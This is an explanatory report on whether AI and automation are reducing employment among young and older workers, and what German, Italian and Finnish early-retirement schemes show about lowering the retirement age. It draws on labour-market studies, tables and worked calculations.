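The American central bank began to raise interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and expensive borrowing makes employers cautious. The Economist reports that Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, two economists at Google, found that job postings in occupations exposed to AI began to fall before ChatGPT appeared, and fell as sharply for senior staff as for junior staff. Morgan Frank and colleagues also found that prospects in exposed jobs began to worsen before ChatGPT.

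A general hiring slump can look like discrimination against the young, because even an equal fall in hiring across all ages would reduce employment most among the young. About a quarter of workers aged 22 to 25 turn 26 each year, so employers have to keep hiring to maintain the size of that group. If they stopped, the group would be empty in four years even if nobody lost a job, while most of the 45-year-olds would still be employed.

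Higher interest rates do not easily explain why young people in less exposed jobs gained ground. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for each occupation's past sensitivity to interest rates, the gap for the youngest workers went from 17.9 to 17.8 points. The sensitivity scores date from before 2020 and may not suit office work very well. The gap also kept widening after rates stopped rising and then began to fall. Tucker attributes up to a quarter of the relative decline to monetary policy.

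Another possible explanation, that employers hired too many people during the pandemic, does not fit the data well. Technology employment expanded sharply in the early 2020s and has softened since, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026), but the gap in the payroll data looks much the same without technology firms or computer occupations. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, and that gain had disappeared by November 2022. A simple correction should have stopped there, but the decline continued for about another 17 points.

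Education is more of a problem for the AI explanation. Exposed jobs tend to require degrees, and adjusting for education halves the estimate for the youngest workers, as the table shows. The pandemic may have left new graduates less prepared, or demand for graduates may have weakened for some other reason. But AI is good at the book knowledge that colleges teach, so the adjustment may also remove part of AI's own effect. The true figure could be the adjusted estimate, the unadjusted one, or something in between.

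Remote work is another possible explanation, since juniors are harder to train at a distance. Adjusting for it reduces the payroll gap only slightly, to 15.2 points, but other researchers using online professional profiles found that it accounted for much more. Fairlie and Wu find some link between remote work and graduate unemployment in 2026.

Entry-level hiring in occupations exposed to AI seems to have fallen by more than the general slump explains. AI is probably part of the cause, because the losses are largest where people hand tasks over to it. How large a part is still unknown, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their figures as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused.

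### Old data on a fast-moving technology

All of these studies describe earlier AI. The Danish records stop at the end of 2024 and cover whether people used chatbots. The exposure scores behind the main payroll results come from ratings by GPT-4, a 2023 model. Fairlie and Wu suggest that 2026 may be the first year companies use AI widely enough for an effect on graduates to be detectable. They also quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who says AI was not good enough to do the jobs that firms were cutting until December 2025. If Andreessen is right, AI's real effect has hardly begun, and most of the fall in young people's employment since 2022 must have another cause or come from employers acting on what they expected AI to do.

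Older workers' apparent safety may not last either. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge that people can write down and teach, while it helps people whose knowledge comes from years of practice. That would explain why experience has protected workers so far, but later systems may be able to do more of what experienced people do.

The payroll data also cannot show whether workers near retirement are losing jobs, because they put everyone from 50 to 69 in one group. Gains among 52-year-olds could hide losses among 62-year-olds, so studies confined to workers over 55, such as the one from Boston College, are needed as well.

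### What the age pattern means for earlier retirement

Employers in German factories and American offices seem to have adjusted to automation mostly by hiring fewer young people. If that is how automation usually works, most of the pensions from a lower retirement age would go to people who still have their jobs. There are exceptions, such as the Turkish factory workers, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite early evidence of more layoffs among exposed college-educated workers in California. But young people who cannot get a first job would benefit from a pension at 60 only if older workers' retirements opened jobs for them.

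How many jobs a lower retirement age opens depends on the employer's plans. The number of people a firm hires equals the number who leave plus the change in its headcount. Suppose an office of 100 plans to shrink to 90 over two years because software now does part of the work. If 10 people would leave in that time anyway, it hires nobody. If a lower retirement age raises the number of leavers to 16, the office hires six people, provided its target is still 90. If only four people would have left anyway and six more now retire, the office again hires nobody, but it avoids six dismissals. Saving those jobs is worthwhile, but it doesn't help graduates looking for their first job.

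The office may not hire someone young, either. Tucker found that after ChatGPT's release, replacement hiring dropped abruptly for early-career workers compared with older workers in the same industries. Junior jobs have become scarce, but retirees mostly leave senior ones. A 23-year-old cannot take over from a 61-year-old accountant, so the firm would have to promote somebody, then fill that person's old job, and so on down until a junior post opened. If AI now does the work of that junior post, the firm can leave it unfilled.

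## Why older and less mobile workers find it harder to adjust

According to AARP, an American organisation for people over 50, the unemployment rate for older workers is usually below the national rate. But older workers who lose a job are much less likely than younger ones to find another.

Every two years, the US government surveys people who lost a job because their workplace closed or moved, their position disappeared or there was too little work. Its main figures cover people who had held the job for at least three years. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026), 3.3 million such people lost their jobs between 2023 and 2025. The table combines that survey's results with those of the previous one, from the bureau's *Long-tenured displaced workers by age, sex, race, Hispanic or Latino ethnicity*.

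| Age | Had a job, January 2026 | Had a job, January 2024 | Unemployed, January 2024 | Out of the labour force, January 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25–54 | 72.9% | 74.5% | 16.7% | 8.8% |
| 55–64 | 57.3% | 55.3% | 16.1% | 28.6% |
| 65 and over | 38.6% | 34.4% | 13.1% | 52.5% |

Older displaced workers were less likely to find new work long before generative AI. In January 2004, 56% of displaced workers aged 55 to 64 had found work, compared with 69% of the youngest group, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Reemployment of displaced workers by age, January 2004* (2004).

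Most of the gap comes from people who had stopped looking for work. If we leave them out, 82% of displaced workers aged 25 to 54 had a job in January 2024, against 77% of those aged 55 to 64. Some of these people could afford to retire and were happy to, so the table overstates the hardship. Others stopped looking because nobody would hire them. The share who stop looking also varies a lot between surveys. Among displaced men aged 55 to 64, it fell from 36.6% in January 2024 to 19.6% two years later.

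People who lose a job often earn less in their next one. Among people of all ages who lost a full-time job and had another by January 2026, about 49% earned at least as much as before, down from 62% in the previous survey. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that AI layoffs are hurting workers aged 35 and over the most and that finding a job takes about five weeks longer. But that age group is too broad to show much about people of 60.

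### Too few years to recoup the cost

Retraining is an investment, and an older worker has less time to earn the money back. Suppose that two people, aged 35 and 60, lose the same job and both plan to retire at 65. Each could retrain at a cost of $30,000 in fees and lost pay, and would then earn $5,000 a year more than in the best job available without retraining. At an interest rate of 5%, the extra pay is worth this much today:

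| | Age 35 | Age 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Years of extra pay | 30 | 5 |
| Value of the extra pay today | $76,900 | $21,600 |
| Cost of retraining | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Gain or loss | +$46,900 | −$8,400 |

The 60-year-old may be just as capable of learning the new work, but would still lose money by retraining. In this example, retraining takes about 7.3 years to pay for itself, so it is no longer worthwhile after about age 57 and a half. A $3,000 course with the same effect on pay would cover its cost in less than a year, which makes it worthwhile at almost any age. The problem is therefore much worse for someone who needs a new occupation than for someone who only has to learn a new program.

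This calculation depends on the time left until retirement, not on age itself. Friedberg (2003), in *The Impact of Technological Change on Older Workers*, found that when computers spread through American workplaces, older people used them less than people in mid-career did because they were about to retire.

Lowering the retirement age would help people who are already too close to retirement to retrain, but it could also put more people in that position. A 55-year-old who expects to work until 65 would gain about $8,600 from the retraining in the example, but would lose $8,400 if they expected to retire at 60. Retraining stops paying off at about age 52 and a half for someone who will retire at 60, and at about 47 and a half for someone who will retire at 55, the pension age Lantz proposes. Anyone who planned to keep working past the new retirement age would be unaffected.

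Employers make a similar calculation. If training a new employee costs $10,000 and the employee then brings in $2,500 a year more than they cost, the employer needs them to stay at least four years to recover the money, even without interest. The employer would lose money on a 62-year-old who will retire at 65, but also on a 30-year-old who will leave after three years, so the argument favours younger applicants only if they tend to stay longer. Training an older worker may also cost more. *Computerization, Obsolescence, and the Length of Working Life* (Hudomiet and Willis, 2021) points out that the knowledge gap between older workers and their younger competitors tends to widen with the years since the older workers left education.

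### Skills that only one employer needs

Experience raises a worker's pay partly because it includes knowledge that is useful only to the current employer. Someone who has spent 25 years at an insurance company knows its old software, its unusual contracts and whom to call when something goes wrong. If she earns $60,000, of which $12,000 reflects that knowledge, and the company replaces her with a machine, other employers will offer her about $48,000 for similar work. A 30-year-old colleague with two years at the company has little of this knowledge to lose, and has time to learn the equivalent at a new employer.

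The pay cut also makes retirement more attractive. She may have planned to work until 67 when she earned $60,000 a year, but she may prefer a smaller pension now to a $48,000 job with a new employer and a longer commute. In the surveys of displaced workers, she would be among those who stopped looking.

Age discrimination may be another reason older applicants are turned down, but it is hard to separate from the others. One employer may reject a woman of 61 because she will retire soon, another because she asks for more pay, and a third because he assumes people her age are slow. All three rejections have the same effect on re-employment figures. CPA Practice Advisor's *Is an Age Bias Pushing Older Americans Out of the Workforce?* (2026) describes job hunting as difficult and emotionally draining for older people, which is believable but does not establish why employers reject them.

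Older workers worry about competing with younger people who use AI. In *Concerns and Strategic Responses of Older Workers Navigating Generative AI*, Nayak, Gautam and Varanasi (2026) interviewed 21 people in India, with an average age of 57, who had left their main career for another job or were about to. They feared that generative AI would make their skills irrelevant. Many had responded by presenting their seniority as something AI lacks, and some had used AI to take on work they would otherwise have avoided. Because the sample was small and the volunteers were recruited largely online, the study can't show how common these experiences are.

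### Moving to where the jobs are

A worker who cannot find a job locally could move. Moving is also an investment, so the retraining example applies equally to it. Older workers are also more likely to own a home, have a spouse with a job nearby, or look after grandchildren or a parent.

Automation can make it harder for homeowners to move by lowering the value of their houses. *Local Shocks and Internal Migration* (Faber, Sarto and Tabellini, 2022) estimates that one more robot per thousand workers lowers house prices in an American commuting zone by about 3.5%, or $7,000 on a $200,000 house. An owner who has paid off the mortgage can absorb that loss, but an owner with 10% equity loses more than a third of it. Both have less to spend on a house in a place with jobs, where prices have not fallen.

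Faber and colleagues studied 722 commuting zones between 1990 and 2015 and, like Acemoglu and Restrepo, predicted robot adoption from each zone's mix of industries. One more robot per thousand workers slowed population growth by 0.78 percentage points a decade, compared with average growth of 9.3%. Growth slowed because fewer people moved in, with almost four fewer arrivals of working age for each added robot. Moves out of the affected zones did not increase, and moves to places less than 300 miles away fell.

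Robots and Chinese imports both destroyed factory jobs, but only robots affected local population. Unlike imports, robots also reduced employment in services, including in jobs that would have attracted educated people from other areas.

Education seems to affect migration more than age does. When robots reduced the employment of people with some college education by 1%, the number of such people in the zone fell by 0.60%, compared with 0.27% for people without college. By age, the fall was 0.57% among people aged 31 to 50, 0.27% among those aged 18 to 30, and somewhere in between among older people. This study therefore does not support the common belief that older people are the least mobile, but it does not test that belief directly, since the figures mostly reflect people who decided not to move in.

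Not all the "less mobile" workers in the case for earlier retirement are old. A 45-year-old machine operator without a degree, in a town whose factory has automated, may find it as hard to get another job as a 61-year-old colleague does. The younger worker would still have to wait 15 years for a pension that starts at 60.

### Older Americans in jobs exposed to AI

Sanzenbacher (2026), in *Are the Careers of Older Workers Being Cut Short by AI?*, studied workers aged 55 and over using the survey behind the official American unemployment rate. Interviewers contact each household for four months in a row, pause for eight months, and then contact it for four more. Sanzenbacher checked whether people who had a job at their fourth interview still had one at their last, a year later.

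The sample covers people whose fourth interview took place between January 2014 and April 2025. It excludes people whose last interview fell during the pandemic, between March 2020 and December 2021, and people whose two interviews were on either side of ChatGPT's launch. Each occupation has an exposure score from 0 to 100 for how well AI can do its tasks. Web designers score 100 and some mining jobs score 0. The average score is 54 and the standard deviation is 18.

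Even before ChatGPT launched, people stayed longer in jobs exposed to AI because these jobs tend to be better paid and less physical. Sanzenbacher therefore examined whether the relationship between exposure and leaving work changed after the launch, adjusting for education, earnings and other characteristics. The figures below are in percentage points per standard deviation of exposure.

| Situation a year later | Effect of exposure before the launch | Change after the launch |
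|---|---|---|
| Not working | −0.55 | +0.50 |
| Unemployed | −0.03 | +0.28 |
| Out of the labour force | −0.54 | +0.28 |
| Retired, by their own account | +0.11 | +0.02 |

The advantage of an exposed job had almost disappeared. Of the four changes, only the increases in not working and in unemployment are statistically significant. About 12% to 14% of older workers stop working each year, so an extra 0.50 percentage points raises the number who stop by roughly 4%.

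The effect is larger in the most exposed occupations. The model predicts that the share of older workers who stop working each year rises from 8.7% to 11.1% for computer programmers, an increase of over 25%, and from 9.9% to 12.1% for accountants. For painters, it barely changes, from 13.5% to 13.7%, so older programmers are still less likely to stop working than older painters. These figures are predictions from the average relationship between exposure and exits, not counts of workers who left.

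Sanzenbacher's results are uncertain for several reasons. Sanzenbacher counts a result as significant at the 10% level, meaning that a result at least that large would turn up by chance less than one time in ten if AI had no effect. Most economists prefer 5%. Testing four outcomes also raises the odds that at least one passes by chance. Sanzenbacher adds that cuts in government research spending may have hit exposed jobs especially hard, which would exaggerate AI's effect, while a boom in AI start-ups may be hiding some of it. Higher interest rates also complicate the estimate. The survey does not follow people who move house, so it misses some of those who lost a job and left town.

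Sanzenbacher's result is compatible with the finding by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that employment of experienced workers in exposed jobs held steady. The most and least exposed fifths of workers in his data are more than two standard deviations apart in exposure, which implies at least one extra exit per 100 older workers a year. If employers replaced none of them, that would be about four per 100 between ChatGPT's launch and mid-2026. The payroll estimate for workers over 50 is too imprecise to rule out a loss of that size.

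Retirement did not rise faster in jobs exposed to AI, which may be the most useful finding for judging the proposal. It should have risen faster if many older people were retiring rather than learning to use AI, as some newspaper stories have described. The clearest increase was in people who had no job and wanted one. A lower retirement age would give them an income, but they have no job to leave. Some of them may still retire, since Sanzenbacher followed people for only a year, and earlier research he cites found that losing a job often leads to early retirement.

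Sanzenbacher also sees a problem with raising the retirement age. In a column for the Center for Retirement Research, he discusses a proposal to raise it for the top 40% of American earners, who have usually found it easier to work longer but are also the most exposed to AI.

### Technology that lets people work longer

Personal computers have a longer record than AI, and they did not simply push older people out of work. Friedberg found that people who used a computer at work retired later than those who did not, partly because people who planned to work longer had more reason to learn to use one. But the working-paper version (Friedberg 2001) used a statistical method meant to separate cause from effect, and the results suggest that using a computer itself made people less likely to retire.

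Hudomiet and Willis estimated how much less older workers used computers than colleagues in their forties, for each occupation and year between 1984 and 2017. If 60% of accountants in their forties used computers and 50% of those in their sixties did, the "knowledge gap" was 10 points. A gap of that size raised the share of older workers who left the labour force each year by 1 to 1.4 percentage points, from an average of 8%. It also led some full-time workers to move into part-time jobs and lowered the annual pay of those who worked all year by about 2.5%. The effects were largest for women and office workers. The effect on leaving the labour force was strongest at ages 60 to 64, and the effect on pay was strongest at 65 to 69.

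Computers led older people to leave the labour force, but the damage was temporary, because by the mid-2010s older workers used computers about as much as younger ones in the same jobs. Computers therefore seem to have shortened the careers of people who had not learned to use them and lengthened the careers of those who had. AI could follow the same course. Sanzenbacher cites a survey in which only 18% of workers aged 50 to 64 used generative AI, a far smaller share than among people in their thirties and forties. However, computers did not raise unemployment among older people, whereas the clearest effect of AI so far is on unemployment.

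How suddenly a technology arrives also affects when older workers retire. Bartel and Sicherman (1993), in *Technological Change and Retirement Decisions of Older Workers*, combined surveys of older American men with data on productivity growth and training. Men retired later in industries where steady technological change came with more on-the-job training. An unexpected acceleration led men to retire earlier, because they had too few working years left to recoup the retraining it required. Generative AI looks much more like an unexpected acceleration than like steady change.

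Industrial robots can help older workers by taking over tasks that wear people out. *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (Altindag, Taha and colleagues, 2026) examined applications for US public disability insurance, which pays people too ill or injured to work. Across 557 commuting zones between 2004 and 2016, one more robot per thousand workers reduced yearly applications by about 8 per 100,000 people of working age. Among people aged 55 to 64, the reduction was about 13 per 100,000, and the share with a job rose by about 0.28 percentage points.

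Altindag and colleagues suggest that robots prevented injuries, or that people with health problems found it easier to stay in work. Prevented injuries probably do not explain the whole pattern. The largest fall was among women aged 55 to 64, at 17 per 100,000, while the estimate for men of that age is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Car makers installed 81% of the new robots, and relief from heavy work in car plants should show up most clearly among older men.

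The benefit also appeared late, with applications falling only in periods that ended in 2015 or later. In the early years of the sample, robots still reduced employment, as Acemoglu and Restrepo had found. Older workers who lost their jobs to the first robots did not benefit from the safer factories that came afterwards. Office workers have even less reason to expect this kind of help from AI, because tasks such as writing reports and checking invoices seldom cause injuries.

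## Who stops working when the retirement age falls

A lower normal or earliest retirement age allows people to retire sooner but doesn't require them to. Germany, Italy and Finland have each given some older workers a way to stop working early, and their pension and employment records show who used it.

### What another year of work is worth

A 63-year-old worker who is eligible for a pension can retire and have her time to herself, or work another year for her wage and usually a higher pension afterwards. Her choice will depend partly on her health, her savings and how much she likes the job, but pension rules can make the extra year worth much less to her than her wage.

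Economists measure this effect with the implicit tax on continued work. They first calculate her pension wealth, which is the value today of all the pension payments she can expect to receive. If she waits a year, she loses a year of payments, but each later payment is usually larger. Börsch-Supan and Coile (2018), in *Social Security Programs and Retirement Around the World*, divide the net loss by her pay:

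implicit tax = (pension wealth if she retires now − pension wealth if she retires in a year) / take-home pay for the extra year

Suppose she takes home 24,000 a year, could start drawing a pension of 12,000 a year today, and expects to live to 85. At an interest rate of 3%, her pension wealth is about 197,000. The implicit tax depends on how much her pension rises if she waits to claim it.

| Rise in yearly pension for waiting a year | Pension wealth if she waits | Loss | Implicit tax |
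|---|---|---|---|
| None | 185,000 | 12,000 | 50% |
| 4% | 192,400 | 4,600 | 19% |
| 6.5% | 197,000 | 0 | 0% |

If delaying her pension does not raise it, half of her pay for the year only replaces the pension she has given up. At lower interest rates, a smaller rise would bring the tax to zero.

Cutting the normal retirement age from 65 to 63 would give her the full pension immediately, so she could better afford to stop working. If the rules gave her no further increase for waiting, her implicit tax would also rise from 19% to 50% or a little more. Someone who has lost a job has no pay to give up, and will usually claim as soon as the pension is worth more than unemployment benefit. Early pensions therefore appeal most to people without work, but most claimants can still be people leaving jobs, because far more people of that age are in work.

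The implicit tax explains less than expected about whether older people work. Börsch-Supan and Coile calculated it for 12 rich countries between 1980 and 2015. In the pooled data, raising the tax from 0% to 100% is associated with a fall in the employment rate of 6.7 percentage points among men aged 60 to 64, and 4.6 points among women. For men of 62, the average tax fell from about 35% around 1990 to about 20% from 2007. On those figures, the fall accounts for only about one point of the 14.9-point rise in employment among men aged 60 to 64 between 1995 and 2016. The relationship also varies a great deal between countries, and about a third of the separate national estimates aren't negative.

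### Why people retire at official ages

This seems to happen partly because people retire at whatever age the government presents as the time to retire. *Reference Points for Retirement Behavior* (Seibold, 2021) used records of 8.6 million Germans who retired between 1992 and 2014. Of those who left a job between the ages of 55 and 67, 29% did so in the month they reached an official retirement age.

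Some official retirement ages come with a financial reason to stop working, but at 65 the reward for working longer increased. Each month of delay after that age added 0.5% to the pension, yet retirements still clustered at 65. German pension rules also contain financial thresholds that are not tied to an official age, such as reaching 35 years of contributions. Seibold compared 644 thresholds of both kinds and found that people responded seven times as strongly to official ages as to money alone.

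Seibold's explanation is that people treat the official age as a reference point for when it is normal to stop, and working past it feels like more of a burden. When the government raised the full-pension age for women by one month for each successive birth month, the cluster of retirements moved with it. Pressure from employers to leave at a set age probably explains little of this, because self-employed people and staff in very small firms, which German dismissal law does not cover, also retire at official ages. Some people may retire at the earliest age because they lack the savings to stop before they can draw a pension.

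Finland provided a similar test in 2005, when it renamed some early pensions as full ones and changed how much they paid. Gruber, Kanninen and colleagues (2019), in *The Effect of Relabeling and Incentives on Retirement*, separated the effects of the two changes and found that the new name alone explains most of the immediate effect on retirement.

A government that lowered the normal retirement age should expect some people to leave good jobs without much financial reason, though not everyone would retire earlier. Seibold simulated raising the German normal retirement age from 65 to 66 and found that people would retire only three months later on average.

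### Germany's full pension at 63

In July 2014, Germany began to let people with at least 45 years of pension contributions retire on a full pension at 63 instead of 65. For people born after 1952, the age rises by two months per birth year until it is back at 65 for those born in 1964. People with 35 years of contributions could already retire at 63, but they lost 0.3% of their pension for every month before the normal retirement age. Someone born in 1952 who retired at 63 under that rule lost 9%, or €90 a month for life on a pension of €1,000. The government presented the reform as a reward for long careers, not as a response to automation, and used the slogan "earned, not given".

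To have 45 years of contributions at 63, a person must have started by 18 and hardly stopped since. Dolls and Krolage (2023), in *'Earned, Not Given'?*, found that 62% of those who qualified had a vocational qualification and only 2% had a university degree. They had built up pensions about 29% larger than the average new pensioner's. Shortly before 63, about half were in ordinary jobs, 23% were in partial or employer-sponsored early retirement, and 8% were short-term unemployed.

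Using a 10% sample of Germans who retired between 2008 and 2020, Dolls and Krolage compared people who had 45 to 47 contribution years at 63 with people who had 40 to about 42. The second group could not reach 45 years before the normal retirement age. Before the reform, the two groups retired at about the same age, after adjusting for education, sex and employment. Afterwards, people who qualified claimed their pensions seven to eight months earlier, and left the labour market earlier by nearly as much. Each one-year cut in the full-pension age brought the average claim forward by 0.3 to 0.4 years.

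The average did not move by the full two years partly because many people would have retired before 65 anyway. The reform mainly gave them a bigger pension. It also led some to retire slightly later. People born in 1954 could retire at 63 with a reduced pension or at 63 and four months without the reduction, and most who would have left at 63 seem to have waited the four months. Overall, though, the reform greatly increased early retirement. The cluster of retirements between ages 63 and 63.5 was 83% larger among people who qualified than in the comparison group.

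The response also differed between people with and without work. The estimates below are Dolls and Krolage's, converted into months.

| Birth year | Earlier claim if working before 63 | Earlier claim if not working before 63 |
|---|---|---|
| 1952 | 3.9 months | 10.3 months |
| 1953 | 3.7 months | 10.2 months |
| 1954 | 4.6 months | 10.0 months |

Roughly a quarter of the people in these two groups had no work, so their retirement vacated no jobs, but they account for nearly half of the total time by which retirement came forward. The split between people with and without work is approximate, because some may have left their jobs once they knew about the reform, planning to live on other benefits until 63. It also leaves out people who were already in partial retirement, because the records do not show whether they were still working.

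The linked survey that Dolls and Krolage used, which covers people aged 59 to 62, shows no sign that the reform favoured people in poor health or short of money. Supporters of such schemes often say that people who started work at 16 or 18 are worn out by their sixties, but 65% of those who qualified described their health as good or better, against 60% in the comparison group. Similarly, 84% said they could make ends meet, against 75%. The survey is small, and only the difference in making ends meet is statistically significant.

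Among people who were under 63 when the law passed, about a third of new pensioners used the scheme. The number of claimants exceeded all expectations, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Was würde das Aus für die «Rente mit 63» bedeuten?* (2026). Rhein-Zeitung's *«Rente mit 63»* (2026) reports that a government pension commission has recommended abolishing the scheme, which some Social Democrats oppose. The federal government also wants to end it, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Rente mit 63 wird abgeschafft* (2026).

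### Italy's Quota 100

Between 2019 and 2021, Italy let people retire at 62 if they had 38 years of contributions. The scheme was called Quota 100 because the two numbers add up to 100. It had no separate penalty for leaving early, but a shorter career earned a smaller pension. Each year of earlier retirement lowered the pension by an average of 3.8% for private-sector employees and 5.2% for public employees.

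Italy's national pension institute and its Parliamentary Budget Office (PBO), which checks the government's finances, studied the Quota 100 early-retirement scheme together. The PBO paper *The Quota 100 mechanism three years after its launch* (2022) puts the number of accepted applications at just under 380,000. Most people retired almost as soon as they could, on average 2.3 years before the ordinary rules would have let them.

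Of the people who became eligible in 2019, 49% had taken the option by the end of 2021. The government had assumed that 85% of eligible private-sector workers and 70% of public-sector workers would leave in the year they qualified, but only about 40% and 36% did. German officials, by contrast, underestimated how many would leave. A government that lowered the age to 60 or 55 would therefore have little basis for a confident forecast.

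About 81% of those who used Quota 100 came straight from a job, and just over 8% had been on income support. About 9% were neither working nor receiving benefits, and the rest were paying voluntary contributions to complete their record. Quota 100 therefore led many people to leave jobs, whether or not employers refilled them, but did little for those who had already lost their jobs to automation or for other reasons.

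Marino (2022) calculated that an unemployed person was about 21 percentage points more likely to take Quota 100 than a similar person with a job. But only 4% of those who became eligible in 2019 were unemployed, and 93% were in work. Long unemployment makes it hard to build up the required 38 years of contributions, so the rule excluded many of the people who most needed the money.

Take-up also varied with income. Other things being equal, people on middle incomes were the most likely to leave work and the best-paid tenth were the least likely. PBO suggests that people on the lowest incomes could not live on the pension they would have received, and that the best-paid had more rewarding jobs that they wanted to keep. A displaced worker who has spent years in and out of poorly paid jobs could also find any pension based on past contributions too small to live on, even if the law let everyone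 claim at 60.

People were also more likely to take up Quota 100 when it let them retire much earlier. Take-up was 4% among those who could retire a month earlier and 74% among those who could retire 20 to 25 months earlier. A small cut in the retirement age may therefore lead few people to retire earlier.

### Finland's unemployment tunnel

Neither the German nor the Italian scheme took into account whether an applicant's job was at risk from automation, and studies of the schemes did not measure that risk. Finland has better evidence on automation because researchers there linked each worker's occupation to a way of leaving work that became available at a known age.

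Finns call the route from unemployment benefit to the old-age pension the "unemployment tunnel". Between 2015 and 2017, someone who lost a job at 59 could draw earnings-related benefit for 500 working days, or about 100 weeks. Anyone who had turned 61 by the time it ran out, and had worked for at least five of the past 20 years, could keep drawing it until the old-age pension began. Job centres seldom required these people to look for work. The tunnel was in effect a bridge benefit, although its official purpose was to insure people against unemployment.

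The government raised the entry age for extended unemployment benefits from 55 to 57 in the 2005 reform, then to 58 in 2012 and 59 in 2015. *Long-Term Effects of Extended Unemployment Benefits for Older Workers* (Kyyrä and Pesola, 2017) studies the first increase, which applied only to people born in 1950 or later. It compares private-sector employees born just before and just after the start of 1950, who were alike except that the younger group had to wait two more years for access. The younger group worked seven months longer between the ages of 54 and 63. There was no clear effect on public-sector workers, who rarely lost their jobs.

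Yashiro, Kyyrä and colleagues (2022), in *Technology, labour market institutions and early retirement*, added automation to the picture. They used official records that link every Finnish employee to an employer, and selected private-sector workers aged 50 to 64 who had been with the same employer for two years. This gave them 3.1 million yearly observations from 2007 to 2017. They gave each occupation a score for its risk of automation, and estimated the chance that a worker would stop working in a given year:

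chance of leaving = *a* + *b*₁*T* + *b*₂*U* + *b*₃*TU* + other characteristics

Here *T* is the automation risk of the worker's occupation, measured in standard deviations above the average, and *U* is 1 if the worker is old enough for the tunnel and 0 otherwise. The effect of a higher automation risk is *b*₁ without the tunnel and *b*₁ + *b*₃ with it. Because the entry age changed twice in these years, Yashiro and colleagues could compare 57- and 58-year-olds who had access to the tunnel with others of the same ages who did not.

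The estimates are 1.1 percentage points for *b*₁, 1.8 for *b*₂ and 1.1 for *b*₃. A higher automation risk therefore raises the yearly chance of leaving work by about 1 point for people without access to the tunnel, and by between 2 and 2.5 points for people with access, depending on the exact method. About 5.1% of people aged 57 and 58 without access left work each year. Adding the estimates to that figure gives the following yearly rates.

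| | Without the tunnel | With the tunnel |
|---|---|---|
| Average automation risk | 5.1% | 6.9% |
| Automation risk one standard deviation higher | 6.2% | 9.1% |

The last figure is almost 80% above the first. The tunnel strengthened the effect of automation risk most among people with only basic or secondary education. It did not clearly change that effect among graduates, although graduates in exposed occupations did leave work more often.

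A high score means that machines could do much of the work, whether or not an employer had bought any. Exposed jobs are also more physical and employ people with less education, who tend to leave work early for other reasons. Using a model that lets the effect of automation risk vary with age, Yashiro and colleagues found that the effect without the tunnel fell from about 1.3 to 0.9 points when they compared people of the same sex, education, marital status and region. The extra effect from the tunnel hardly changed, so differences in education do not explain it. Differences in working conditions still might, if people in the hardest jobs are also the most eager to leave once they can be paid to do so.

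### Whether the tunnel helped exposed workers or pushed them out

From these results, the tunnel seems to have been well targeted. It paid only people who had lost a job, and it drew in people from exposed occupations much more than others. Closing it would not keep all of them in work. Yashiro and colleagues simulated careers from age 50 to 63 and found that, with the tunnel open from 57, people in high-risk occupations were 16 percentage points less likely to be still employed at 63 than people in low-risk ones. Without the tunnel, the gap was still 10 points, and those out of work would have had to find another source of income.

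However, the tunnel did more than insure people who were losing their jobs anyway, because it raised the number who left. In the table, 9.1% of people in high-risk occupations leave each year with the tunnel and 6.2% without it, so just under a third of those who left would otherwise have stayed for at least another year. Kyyrä and Pesola's finding of seven months of extra work also supports this, and they found no sign that people who had to wait longer for the tunnel drew more disability or sickness benefits instead.

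Employers contributed to this. A manager who has to cut staff will find it easier to dismiss someone of 59 who has an income until retirement than someone of 45 with a mortgage and no guaranteed income. *Shortening the period of extended unemployment benefits increases employment among older workers* (2020), published by VATT, the Finnish state's economic research institute, states that the scheme encourages companies to target older workers. Kyyrä and Pesola add that its main users were large firms that were downsizing. Finland tried to discourage this by charging employers a share of the cost, from nothing for small firms to 80% for the largest. Earlier Finnish research found that such charges reduced early exits, but they evidently did not stop them.

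The records do not show how many of these people were glad to go, because workers count as unemployed whether they asked to be made redundant or lost their jobs against their will. Yashiro and colleagues nonetheless conclude that governments should close such routes, partly because people who expect to leave at 59 have little reason to retrain at 55. This reasoning is sound for workers who could learn another job in time, but weaker for a 60-year-old whose occupation is disappearing and who could not recover the cost of retraining even if the route were closed.

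Finland has decided to end extended unemployment benefits for older workers. According to *New type of restructuring protection introduced for persons aged 55 or over* (2022), from Kela, the national social insurance agency, nobody born in 1965 or later will have access to them, and they will end for everyone in 2030. Since January 2023, people who lose their jobs at 55 or over after at least five years with an employer can instead get about a month's pay, up to six months of training and five extra days of paid leave to look for work. Employers with large payrolls pay a fee when they dismiss such a worker. The change gives people a reason to stay in the labour market, but a month's pay does not replace an income until 65.

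The Finnish studies also leave out younger colleagues, so they cannot show whether dismissing older workers saved younger workers' jobs. A firm that cuts ten jobs by dismissing ten people near 60 may be sparing ten people in their thirties, which is the exchange between generations that supporters of a lower retirement age want. But the firm might have cut fewer jobs if older workers had not been able to draw unemployment benefits until they retired.

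## Whether younger workers fill the jobs that retirees leave

Governments have lately raised retirement ages more often than they have lowered them. *In medio stat victus* (Boeri, Garibaldi and Moen, 2021) cites a count of 70 reforms that raised the age and 30 that lowered it in 15 European Union countries between 1995 and 2007. Most of the evidence on whether younger workers fill retirees' jobs therefore comes from older workers who had to stay in work. If younger people are kept out of jobs when older workers stay, earlier retirement may open jobs for them, though the two effects need not be symmetrical.

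Economists disagree about how many younger people lose out when older workers stay in their jobs, largely because they have studied the question at different scales. Those who compare whole countries generally find no loss, but those who follow individual firms usually find some.

### Comparisons between countries

Jonathan Gruber, Kevin Milligan and David Wise led the best-known study, which covers 12 countries over more than 20 years. It relates employment among people aged 55 to 64 to employment among people in their early twenties. According to Boeri and colleagues, the study contains no evidence that higher employment among older people reduced employment among the young. If anything, employment in the two groups rose together. Alicia Munnell and April Wu reached much the same conclusion for American states.

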